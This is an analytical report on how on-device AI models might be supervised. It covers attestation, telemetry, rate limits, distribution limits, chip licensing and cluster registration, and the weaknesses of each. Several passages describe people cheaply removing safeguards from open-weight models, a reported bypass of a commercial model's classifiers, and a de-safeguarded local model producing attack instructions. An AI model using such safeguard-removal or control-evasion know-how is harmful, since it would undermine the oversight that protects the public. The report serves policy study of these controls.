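# Device attestation, mandatory telemetry and distribution limits for AI models that run on phones and laptops

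## Why a model on a phone or laptop is hard to supervise

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own phone, laptop or desktop, with no server needed. Most people instead use AI through an app or website that sends their text to a data centre, where a model produces an answer and sends it back. Companies and governments do nearly all their supervision of AI use somewhere along that route, so most of it is unavailable for on-device models. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed three kinds of substitute: attestation, in which a device's hardware certifies what the device is and what software it started with; telemetry and rate limits, which make the device report its use of AI or ration it; and distribution limits, which restrict who may publish, host, download or hold a model. Whether any of these could work, and whether a government could get it adopted, depends a good deal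 on which means of supervision are lost without the server.

### What a provider can do from a server

A company that hosts a model sees every request. Users sign in with an account, so the company has some idea who they are and can ban them. It also keeps logs. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, OpenAI could produce them because they were stored on its own servers.

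Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes most of the remaining tools, as applied to Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Small automated classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work. When a classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model. Subscribers have a weekly usage limit, and for the first week after the model's return they could use no more than half of it on Fable 5. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it can replace a weak classifier for every user at once.

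These tools all fail when the model runs on the user's own machine. The user doesn't need an account because the model doesn't run on a remote service. If the software keeps a log, it is stored on the user's disk, and the user can delete it. A developer can ship a filter with the model, but the user can choose not to run it. Only the speed of the hardware limits use. A developer who regrets releasing a model has no connection through which to withdraw it.

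### Weights, and how they fit on a laptop

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model has learned (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Whoever has the file can run and alter the model. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the weights of their main models on servers, but anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the files online eleven days later.

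A model's size determines which machines it fits on. Its size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 120 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a common format for publishing weights, needs 240 gigabytes, more memory than any ordinary laptop has. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, called quantization, cuts this to 60 gigabytes and reduces accuracy, often only slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15* gives Nvidia's figure that a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory can hold up to 200 billion parameters at 4 bits. Those parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on.

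Even when compressed, the largest models are too big for phones and laptops. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The strongest open-weight models therefore run on company servers, while personal devices run smaller related models, which developers often train using a larger model as the teacher.

### Who holds the switch

On-device models divide into two sorts, and almost every question about controlling them has a different answer for each.

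A vendor-controlled model is one that a phone or operating-system maker installs, updates and can switch off. Google's Gemini Nano, which runs locally on Android phones, is the standard example. Through software updates, the vendor can add a filter, set a quota, start collecting usage data or remove the model. This gives the vendor a fair part of the control it would have if the model ran on its servers.

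A user-installed model is one whose files the user downloaded and runs with software of their choice, such as LM Studio or Ollama, two programs for running open-weight models on a PC. No company has a channel to such a model. A government that wants Gemini Nano to behave differently can contact Google, but for a downloaded model running in Ollama it would have to contact the user, whose identity it may not know.

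Microsoft's Foundry Local is an intermediate case. The software lets developers ship models inside their applications, from a catalogue that Microsoft curates but does not preinstall. The developer keeps some control over the model for as long as the user keeps the application. But the catalogue consists largely of open-weight families such as Qwen, Mistral and Phi, so a user who dislikes the application's restrictions can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

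### The June 2026 suspension

The clearest demonstration of what server control can do came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Three days earlier the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government feared that hostile users would exploit it.

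Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow finding, but the company complied the same day. Two weeks later the US government exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

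The letter's legal basis is shaky. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and one Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the order. Even so, sending it to a single company shut off a model worldwide within hours, and the public regained access to a repaired version nineteen days later.

Had Commerce sent such a letter to a company that had already published its weights, the company could have taken down the download page, but every existing copy would have kept working, with the flaw still in it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the general point that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. Anthropic reports that it tested whether other models could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, and that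 every model it tried did, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, whose weights are published. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its model was not exceptional, but if the result is right, the suspension withheld very little from an attacker who was willing to use a Chinese model.

It may also have made local models more attractive. Days after the letter, President Macron of France warned American AI executives about the damage if the United States can "turn off the switch" overnight. National Law Review now lists the lack of an American off switch as a selling point of Chinese open-weight models.

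### What a laptop can run in late 2026

Laptops have improved quickly. Nvidia's RTX Spark, a chip for Windows laptops that the company scheduled for October 2026, shares up to 128 gigabytes of memory between its main and graphics processors. Nvidia says this is enough to run models with 120 billion parameters, and Engadget's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is good for Windows* gives a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters as an example. Apple's top laptops have offered the same amount of memory since at least 2024.

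These machines are expensive. A small desktop computer with the same Nvidia chip costs $4,700, according to Android Authority's *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark looks like a PC chip*. The article's reviewer found it essentially impossible to run any advanced model on a Windows laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Memory speed matters as well as capacity, because a simple model has to read all its weights from memory once to produce each word or fragment of a word. The Nvidia chip reads 273 gigabytes a second, so a simple 60-gigabyte model would produce four or five fragments a second, slower than most people read. Many recent models run faster because they use only part of their weights at each step.

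Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models by how long ago the closed models first did as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects one research group's estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. National Law Review reports the findings of CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

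| Date | Source | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Open models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open models of any size | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models of any size | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI, in National Law Review | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
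| July 2026 | CAISI, in National Law Review | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |

Only the first row covers machines that a person might have at home, and it is old. Epoch AI also warned that developers tend to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

For laptops, there are more recent but rougher figures from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article published on Hugging Face in May 2026, tracked the best open model that fits on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro. The best score rose from 10 to 47 in two years, while the laptop's memory stayed the same. By August, the investor Tunguz had reported a score of 52 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits and so doesn't need a top-end machine. For comparison, *How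 far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded Fable 5 at 60 in mid-June and closed models reaching 51 in early March. If the scores are comparable (the index's mix of tests changes from time to time), a good laptop in August could run a model close to the best closed model of five or six months earlier.

### Will the gap close?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it should. They begin with an empirical rule about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in which C is the amount of computation that went into training:

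L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

More computation always lowers a model's loss, but by less and less, and no budget brings it below 1.7. Suppose two developers both start by spending $1,000. The "meek" one spends $1,000 every time, but her effective computation still grows about 3.9 times a year, because chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms make each unit of computation worth 2.8 times as much. The rich one gets the same gains and also multiplies his spending by about 3.6 a year, so his effective computation grows fourteenfold. The gap in loss between them widens at first, then shrinks as both approach the floor. With the paper's values, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 by the tenth. An older estimate of the exponent moves the peak to around ten years.

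A second calculation is more relevant to laptops, because far more people want to run a model than train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, on the slowest trend they found. At that rate, the gap between the largest models and those a user with a fixed budget can run closes much faster than it does for training, and eventually that user can run the largest model there is. This assumes that somebody makes a model of that quality available, which a distribution limit would try to prevent.

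The argument holds only if lower loss means greater ability, better algorithms reach small developers as quickly as large ones, and everyone learns from the same fixed body of human text. The last condition looks weakest. Gundlach and colleagues are themselves unsure what happens when developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for success at tasks) or on model-generated data, and the leading companies now do a great deal of both. Their evidence is also mixed. Models within a fixed price range had moved closer to the best, but the gap was constant or growing when models were compared by parameter count. Epoch AI's two estimates of the gap for open models of any size, three months and then four, don't show it closing either.

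The size of the gap between closed models and those that run on personal devices may matter less for supervision than it seems. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability and the lag stays at half a year, people can have that ability on their own machines half a year later, even if closed models have improved further by then.

### The worries, and the three controls

Governments mostly have criminal misuse in mind. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists malware, credential theft and fraud, including a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. Others add help with biological weapons. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that users can remove the safeguards a developer trains into an open-weight model, so those safeguards offer limited protection.

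RUSI also notes that most documented misuse so far has involved closed models, but misuse of those models is easier to document. OpenAI caught the Cambodian network because it could see what the network was doing, and nobody has that view of a model running on someone's own device. However, a joint British and American assessment found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models at hacking, so the most dangerous abilities probably remain on servers for now.

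Attestation is a signed statement from a device's secure hardware about what the device is and what software it started with. The signing key is stored in a protected part of the chip, called the root of trust, where ordinary programs cannot read it. Some phone apps already rely on such checks. For AI, a developer might send weights only to devices that pass, or a chip might refuse to run a model that lacks an approved signature. Both approaches work by withholding something the user wants. A model already on the disk can run offline without anyone's approval, so the check has to be in the download, the operating system or the chip.

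Mandatory telemetry would require a device to send a company or an authority data about its use, such as which models ran and for how long. A rate limit would cap how much computation, or how many outputs, the device allows in a given time. Client-side scanning, which is similar to telemetry, checks content on the device and reports matches. A vendor can add all of these to its own model with an update. On a user-installed model, they last only as long as the owner cannot replace the software with a version that lacks them, so they would probably depend on device attestation. No known law requires telemetry from models that people install themselves, so the evidence about how such a rule would fare comes from other fields, such as cryptocurrency mining and private messaging.

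Distribution limits are rules on who may publish, host, sell, download or hold a model. They work best at chokepoints, the few companies or stages that a product must pass through and where a government can enforce a rule. Model-hosting sites and app stores are the obvious candidates. But weights are ordinary files, every download creates another complete copy, and a 60-gigabyte model fits on a memory stick. Limits are therefore easier to enforce before publication, when a government has to deal with only one company, than afterwards, when it has to reach everyone who kept the file.

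## Research proposals for controls built into hardware

A government can do little about a model file once it has spread, so some researchers have proposed controls on the machines that run it. These range from optional safety software on a home computer to chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. Most of the proposals are meant for data centres, where companies train the largest models, and few cover phones or laptops.

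### Voluntary safeguards for local AI

*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) directly addresses models that run on personal devices. Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer at Drexel University, reviewed existing safeguards and laws and found that both assume an identifiable company runs the model and can monitor its use. To tell whether someone was using a local model for private data analysis or for deepfakes, the authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

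The review includes a small test, which Sokhansanj does not present as rigorous. In May 2025 Sokhansanj gave the same harmful requests to chatbots on company servers and to models running on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The server-based chatbots refused to write false election information, except that the chatbot of the French company Mistral wrote some about the United States but declined to write any about France. The local models generally complied. Most of them refused a request for violent content, but a small Qwen model whose safeguards someone had removed gave explicit instructions for attacks on buildings. Sokhansanj cites one group that removed safeguards from models with up to 70 billion parameters for under $200, and another that needed only 100 examples and an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

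Sokhansanj makes three technical proposals, all voluntary. Open-source communities would write standards for labelling AI-generated content and enforce them through peer review and reputation, with open tools to detect unlabelled material. Developers would build "ethical runtime environments", software layers around a local model in which users set their own limits. For example, a therapist could block output that might harm vulnerable patients. The software would also check that nobody had swapped the model for a malicious copy, and the user could change or disable any of these controls. Automated tools would scan public code repositories for risky projects, and the communities themselves would certify responsible ones.

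One policy proposal is polycentric governance, an idea that the economist Elinor Ostrom applied to climate change, in which many overlapping bodies (regulators, standards organisations, model-hosting sites, trade unions) each make rules at their own level. Another is to involve the people AI affects in writing the rules, as Canada did when developing the impact assessment that its federal agencies must complete before using AI in policy. A third is a safe harbour, which protects developers and users from liability if they take verifiable precautions. Ohio has one for companies that follow good cybersecurity practice. A California bill from early 2025, SB 813, would have offered one to AI developers who accept oversight by a body that the state's attorney general designates.

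These measures would mainly help people who want to use them. A fraudster would turn off the runtime environment, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes any external safeguard released alongside the weights as trivial to disable. The safe harbour would be more effective because it would influence developers who have money and a reputation to lose. But protection from lawsuits would matter little to someone whom no victim could trace, and Sokhansanj accepts that tracing harm from local AI may be impossible.

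### Which mechanisms exist, and for whom

The runtime environments borrow from trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose contents even the device's owner cannot read or change. Sokhansanj would leave the user in control, whereas researchers in hardware governance would mostly give that control to a regulator, often without asking whether engineers could build what they describe. Ansari (2026) tries to answer that question in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

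Ansari, of the University of Chester, lists twenty mechanisms: seven for monitoring chip activity, six for verifying claims about that activity and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari gives each mechanism one of four ratings. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" means only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating.

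Five months later, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applied the same scale to twenty mechanisms for inference (running a finished model). The table lists both sets. Some hardware mechanisms appear twice because different versions have different ratings.

| Rating | Hardware mechanisms | Inference mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising AI workloads in cooperative data centres; power monitoring; analysis of trade data on chips; on-site inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; reporting of large training runs | Token counts; counts of reasoning and cached tokens; tracking which region served a request; customer identity and logs; signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; visible reasoning; access tiers; output filters; regional restrictions; rate limits; permissions for AI agents; sandboxes for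 tools; suspension of customers or models |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised AI workloads; identity checks on cloud customers; locating chips by signal delay; chip registries; attestation using existing secure hardware; limits on cluster size; wider controls on chip production | Classifying requests by the parts of a model they activate; attestation that a model ran in a protected area |
| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; attestation of AI workloads; proof of how a model was trained; tamper-proof processors that record a chip's activity; attestation that resists hostile states; off-switches; remote slowing or disabling; training licences enforced by the chip | Mathematical proofs that a given model produced an output; a hardware-backed certificate for every output |
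| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs; on-chip limits on networking | Energy use per request as a regulatory signal |

Ansari rated fifteen of the twenty inference mechanisms as currently deployable, meaning that a major provider already had the underlying commercial technology in production. He based the ratings on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A regulator would often need more than the existing technology provides. For example, providers publish the results of capability tests, but none of them signs the results in a way that would let an outsider verify them.

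A second person re-rated a random sample of seven of the inference mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, using a weighted version that treats a near miss as a minor disagreement. The unweighted version gives 0.53. Ansari notes that seven mechanisms are too few for either number to be strong evidence.

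Ansari rated commercial providers and treated consumer hardware as a gap in coverage. For on-device models, that gap matters more than the ratings. Rate limits, for example, are deployable in the sense that OpenAI can cap a customer's requests. Google could probably apply some of the fifteen mechanisms to a model it controls, such as Gemini Nano, but nobody could apply them to a model that users install themselves.

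Ansari also asked whom each mechanism would stop. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a hostile user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state. None is adequate if the deployer, the party that operates the model, has the resources of a state. The figures for users apply only if someone else, usually a cooperative company, is the deployer. On a laptop the user and the deployer are the same person, who may also have retrained the model to remove its safeguards.

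Ansari proposes that governments fall back on controls in the chip for models that run unsupervised on consumer machines. But the hardware taxonomy mostly covers data-centre chips. It treats Arm's protected-computing technology as an edge case that might help monitor inference on small devices, and warns that researchers keep finding flaws in the protected areas such devices already have. Together, the two taxonomies largely leave out laptops.

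### A chip that needs a licence

The control that would reach furthest into a device is offline licensing, in which a chip works normally only while it holds a current permit that an authority has signed. Ansari describes several versions. The most detailed circuit design is by a researcher named Petrie, and it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds small security blocks into the chip and hard-wires the authority's public key into them. With this key a block can check the authority's signature but cannot forge it.
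2. A block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and the number. Because the number is new each time, nobody can use an old licence again.
5. The block adds to a usage allowance, which then falls with every authorised computation. At zero, the block switches off the part of the chip that it guards, and the chip stops working properly until the next licence arrives.

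The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, because a licence is a small file that the owner can load at any time. In a milder version proposed by the research organisation RAND, the chip continues to run at 1% of its normal performance after the licence expires. Intel already sells a technically similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features after purchase.

Petrie's blocks would each need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Ansari thinks this transistor budget is tight, since the blocks would also need protection against physical attack. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Rahman (2026) adds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*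 that no current chip has offline licensing and that manufacturers could not add it to most of the chips already in use.

Issuing the licences would be one of the easier parts of running this system on hundreds of millions of laptops. If 300 million laptops each renewed once a month, the authority would have to sign about 116 licences a second, a routine load for a large payment company. But if one renewal in a thousand failed, 300,000 people a month would have slowed or disabled laptops and need help. Somebody would also have to make exceptions for hospitals and for people who go weeks without internet access.

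The authority would also need grounds for refusing. With data-centre chips it can ask who owns them, where they are and whether they belong to an undeclared training project. About a laptop it would know little except that the owner wants to keep using it. The allowance is based on how much a chip computes, which is a reasonable way to find somebody training a very large model, but running a small model takes far less computation. A fraudster who writes emails with a local model might well use the graphics chip less in a month than a neighbour who plays video games, so an allowance low enough to stop the fraudster would stop the neighbour first. Ansari reports a related warning from a researcher named Puri that lowering computation limits far enough to catch miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

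A chip could instead be designed to recognise AI work and ration only that. In cooperative data centres, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against people who disguise their workloads. Laptops also routinely use AI for ordinary tasks, such as blurring the background of a video call.

Controls on phones and laptops would also have to withstand attackers who own the device. Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect, because opening up chips one at a time in a laboratory is too expensive to repeat thousands of times. That reasoning applies to an opponent who needs thousands of chips, but someone with a laptop needs only one. If anybody found a flaw that software alone could exploit, everyone else could download the method. This is a real possibility, since researchers have published a series of attacks on SGX,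 the protected area in many Intel processors.

Even a sound design would not cover laptops people already own, and foreign governments would object to it. Ansari rates remote disabling as speculative on political grounds because it would let a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, shut down machines elsewhere. The June suspension of Fable 5 has presumably made that worry easier to explain. The Chip Security Act concerns a narrower control, location checks on graphics processors.

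### Registering large machines

A government could also leave the chips unchanged and require owners to register large clusters (groups of linked chips). Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement to restrict AI training. Under that proposal, owners would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

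Rahman is concerned that a developer could split a training run across many sites, each below the threshold, and link them over ordinary internet connections. The developer would want chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but hold 4,000 gigabytes, more than three times as much, so each site can work on a larger model. Rahman therefore proposes a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind attached to data-centre chips, which is the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeded either limit would need registration. Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and that the developer would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality.

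Rahman set the limits so that they wouldn't affect ordinary users. Research workstations with four to eight graphics chips fall below them, as do Nvidia's DGX-class servers, which have 640 gigabytes of memory, and rendering farms whose cards don't use high-bandwidth memory. Rahman doesn't mention laptops, but the best have 128 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of the limit, and it isn't high-bandwidth memory.

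The proposal would also do little about the use of models on larger machines. At 4 bits per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold about 2.5 trillion parameters, so an unregistered cluster could run nearly any open-weight model, though not the largest, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. To cover a good laptop, a government would have to lower the memory limit by at least 90% and count other kinds of memory, which would also cover the workstations that Rahman wants to exempt.

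Rahman's other recommendations would also be hard to scale down. Rewards for whistleblowers work because an illicit operation with hundreds of sites needs many staff, any of whom could report it. Financial investigators can spot an organisation that spends millions of dollars on chips. Someone with one laptop has no staff who could report them, and buying a laptop looks like any other purchase.

### What the chip would have to see

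Registration lets an authority know that a machine exists, but monitoring how people use it would require a component inside the machine. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers a coprocessor that examines the computations on an AI chip for signs of malicious use. Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, sees the appeal of having the chip do the monitoring that developers of open-weight models cannot.

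Ball rejects the idea because it would be, at the very least, "a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI computing hardware". At worst, it would give the government a back door for watching everything the chips compute. He cites the wiretapping access that American law requires telecoms companies to build into their networks, which Chinese hackers exploited. He also expects that inspection could push AI use into a kind of underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models on their own machines. Ball was writing about the hardware behind the most advanced AI, but his objection is stronger for a laptop, whose chip also handles the owner's letters, photographs and bank details.

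Researchers who propose hardware controls address some of Ball's concerns, though not in reply to him. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues would base the security processor on open-source designs so that outsiders could check it for back doors. For some operations they would require the consent of all or most of a group of governments, which would make abuse by any one of them harder. Other designs would let a chip prove a single fact about a computation, such as its total size, without revealing the model or the data. Some of these researchers share Ball's worries. Sastry and colleagues warn that oppressive governments could misuse tools such as chip registries, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield say that intrusive measures risk infringing civil liberties.

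These answers are fairly good for a chip that only counts operations or reports its location. An open design that reports only one number reveals little about the owner, although any flaw in it would be present in every chip. They don't help much with what Ball describes, because a chip that decides whether a use is malicious has to examine the use itself. Harmful use on a laptop doesn't stand out by its quantity, so the chip could catch it only by reading what the owner types, which would invade the owner's privacy.

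### The open-weight paradox

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting the weights themselves may move risk instead of reducing it, an outcome similar to Ball's underground market. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and is partly concerned with countries that cannot train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. For the rest, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have AI that no foreign company controls, so they have strong reasons to get round a restriction. Gomes expects demand to move to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where the authorities would see less of it than before.

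He compares three policies. If a government only restricts weights, people use the models where auditors can't see them. If it also offers a monitored cloud service at a subsidised price, more people use the models where auditors can see them, though determined evaders still avoid the service. He prefers to let the weights circulate and have the hardware check for compliance wherever the model runs, through attestation and similar mechanisms.

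The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that people evade chip export controls. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those tools are mostly services like ChatGPT, whose providers can see what employees type. Neither example shows how many people would turn to hidden copies if a government restricted open weights, rather than settle for a supervised service or give up.

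For laptops, a restriction would mainly deprive the authorities of the public record of downloads and modified versions on hosting sites. That record is useful for tracking which models are in circulation but contains little information about any one user.

Gomes adds that restricting weights doesn't prevent the most dangerous technique, retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own retraining service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. This is a fair argument against treating closed models as safe, although OpenAI can at least monitor or close the service.

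To prevent the removal of safeguards, Sokhansanj proposes that chips log training runs and cap the computation available to any workload without attestation. But researchers he cites removed safeguards in only an hour on one consumer graphics card. A cap low enough to prevent that would make the card useless for much of what people buy it for, unless every game and video editor also obtained attestation.

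Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and attestation at scale are unsolved problems. The chips he wants do not exist yet, so a government that decides now can restrict weights, leave them unrestricted, or offer people a supervised service that is good enough to use. The supervised service needs no new hardware and might attract people who run models locally to save money, but probably not those who do it for privacy.

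## Attestation on phones: Google's and Apple's device checks

The compliance-checking chips that Gomes wants do not exist yet, but phones have had a simpler form of attestation for about ten years. An app's server can check whether a phone is a genuine device running an approved operating system, and refuse service if it is not. Developers use this check mainly to prevent fraud and cheating, but it could also determine which phones receive an AI model.

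### How a phone proves its state

A phone signs its attestation with a private key that stays in its secure hardware, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed document that contains a public key and some facts about that key.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* and the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* describe how this works on Android. Suppose a bank's server wants to check a customer's phone:

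1. The server sends the phone a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The bank's app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a new key pair. This hardware is either a protected area of the main processor or, on some phones, a separate chip called StrongBox.
3. The secure hardware writes a certificate for the new public key. The certificate includes the challenge, the date of the latest security patch, the name of the app and a description of the software that the phone started with. The hardware signs it with a special attestation key.
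4. The app sends this certificate to the server along with several others, which form a chain. The key in each certificate signed the next one, and the certificate at the top, called the root certificate, belongs to Google.
5. The server checks the signatures, the challenge and the facts about the phone, and looks for the certificates on Google's public list of revoked ones. Then it accepts or refuses.

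Like the random number in a chip licence, the challenge stops anyone from reusing an old answer. The server has to do the checking, because software on a compromised phone could falsely report success.

The facts about start-up come from another chain of checks, which also begins in hardware. At the factory, the manufacturer embeds a certificate in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the phone switches on, it uses that certificate to check the first program that loads, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Android records one of four results:

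| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Verified (green) | All the start-up software matches the manufacturer's certificate |
| Self-signed (yellow) | All the start-up software matches a certificate that the owner installed |
| Unverified (orange) | The owner has unlocked the phone, which can now run any operating system |
| Failed (red) | The software failed the check, so the other start-up facts are worthless |

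The app's name is less reliable because it comes from the operating system, not the secure hardware. Android's documentation calls it the platform's "belief", and it may be wrong if someone has taken over the operating system.

### Play Integrity and App Attest

Google's Play Integrity service examines certificates for the many developers who would rather not do it themselves. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains the service's three verdicts, all of which have relied on secure hardware since May 2025 on phones with Android 13 or later. "Basic" means the check ran on a physical Android device, which the owner may have unlocked. "Device" requires a locked phone with a certified manufacturer's operating system. "Strong" also requires security updates from the past year, a condition that Google expected to reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%.

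Play Integrity also reports whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes. Google returns the verdict to the developer, who decides whether to refuse the user, ask for more proof of identity or do nothing.

Apple's equivalent is App Attest. According to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), the app has the Secure Enclave, the protected processor in Apple devices, create a key pair. The developer's server issues a challenge, and an Apple server examines data from the device before returning a signed attestation. After that, the phone can sign requests with the same key without contacting Apple. Each signature includes a counter that must go up every time, so a server can detect a copied request. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* tells developers to check the certificates against Apple's root certificate, much as Android developers check them against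 Google's. Since iOS 27, an attestation also shows the app's version number and whether the app came from the App Store, a test programme or somewhere else.

### A permit for a model

Nobody has to invent much to apply this to AI. Suppose a phone maker has a model with 3 billion parameters, which takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and wants it to run only on unmodified phones. A "model permit" could work like this:

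1. The company encrypts the weights with a secret model key and puts the encrypted file on its download site. Anyone can copy the file, but it is useless without the key.
2. The phone's secure hardware creates a key pair of its own, and the company's server sends a challenge.
3. The phone returns an attestation. The server checks that the phone is locked, that the start-up result is green, that the security patches are recent and that the request comes from the company's own app.
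4. If everything is in order, the server encrypts the model key with the phone's public key and sends it. This short message is the permit, and only that phone can open it.
5. The phone recovers the model key, decrypts the weights and runs the model, with no internet connection if necessary.
6. After 30 days the permit expires, and the phone has to pass a new check.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends that companies running models on their own equipment use a similar arrangement. It treats the release of weights as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the machine's approved state.

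For a vendor-controlled model, this would restore some of the control that a server gives. The company could keep the model off unlocked phones, where an owner could remove a filter or a usage quota. If it found a flaw in the filter, it could refuse to renew permits for the old version of the app. That version would stop working over the next 30 days, which is much slower than the few hours Anthropic needed to suspend Fable 5 in June. A one-day permit would be faster, but the model would stop working for anyone who spent a weekend without a signal. An offline phone also has to check the permit's expiry against its own clock, which owners can usually change.

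A bigger weakness is that the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them. The secure hardware can protect a small key, but the model runs on the phone's ordinary processors and memory. Microsoft warns that highly privileged software may be able to read decrypted weights unless the hardware protects the whole path, including the AI accelerator. A locked operating system makes this difficult for most owners, but a leak can still be likely across many phones. In a hypothetical case where the company issues permits to 100 million phones and each owner has a one in ten million chance of extracting and publishing the weights, there would be ten leaks on average, and the chance of no leak would be about one in 22,000. A bank can tolerate a few phones that cheat because each does limited damage, but a leak from one phone lets everybody run the model as a user-installed model.

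### Weights that are already public

The permit works only by withholding the model key, so it cannot restrict a model whose weights anyone can already download without one. For example, a user can download the ordinary file for a small Qwen model and run it in an app that never contacts a permit server.

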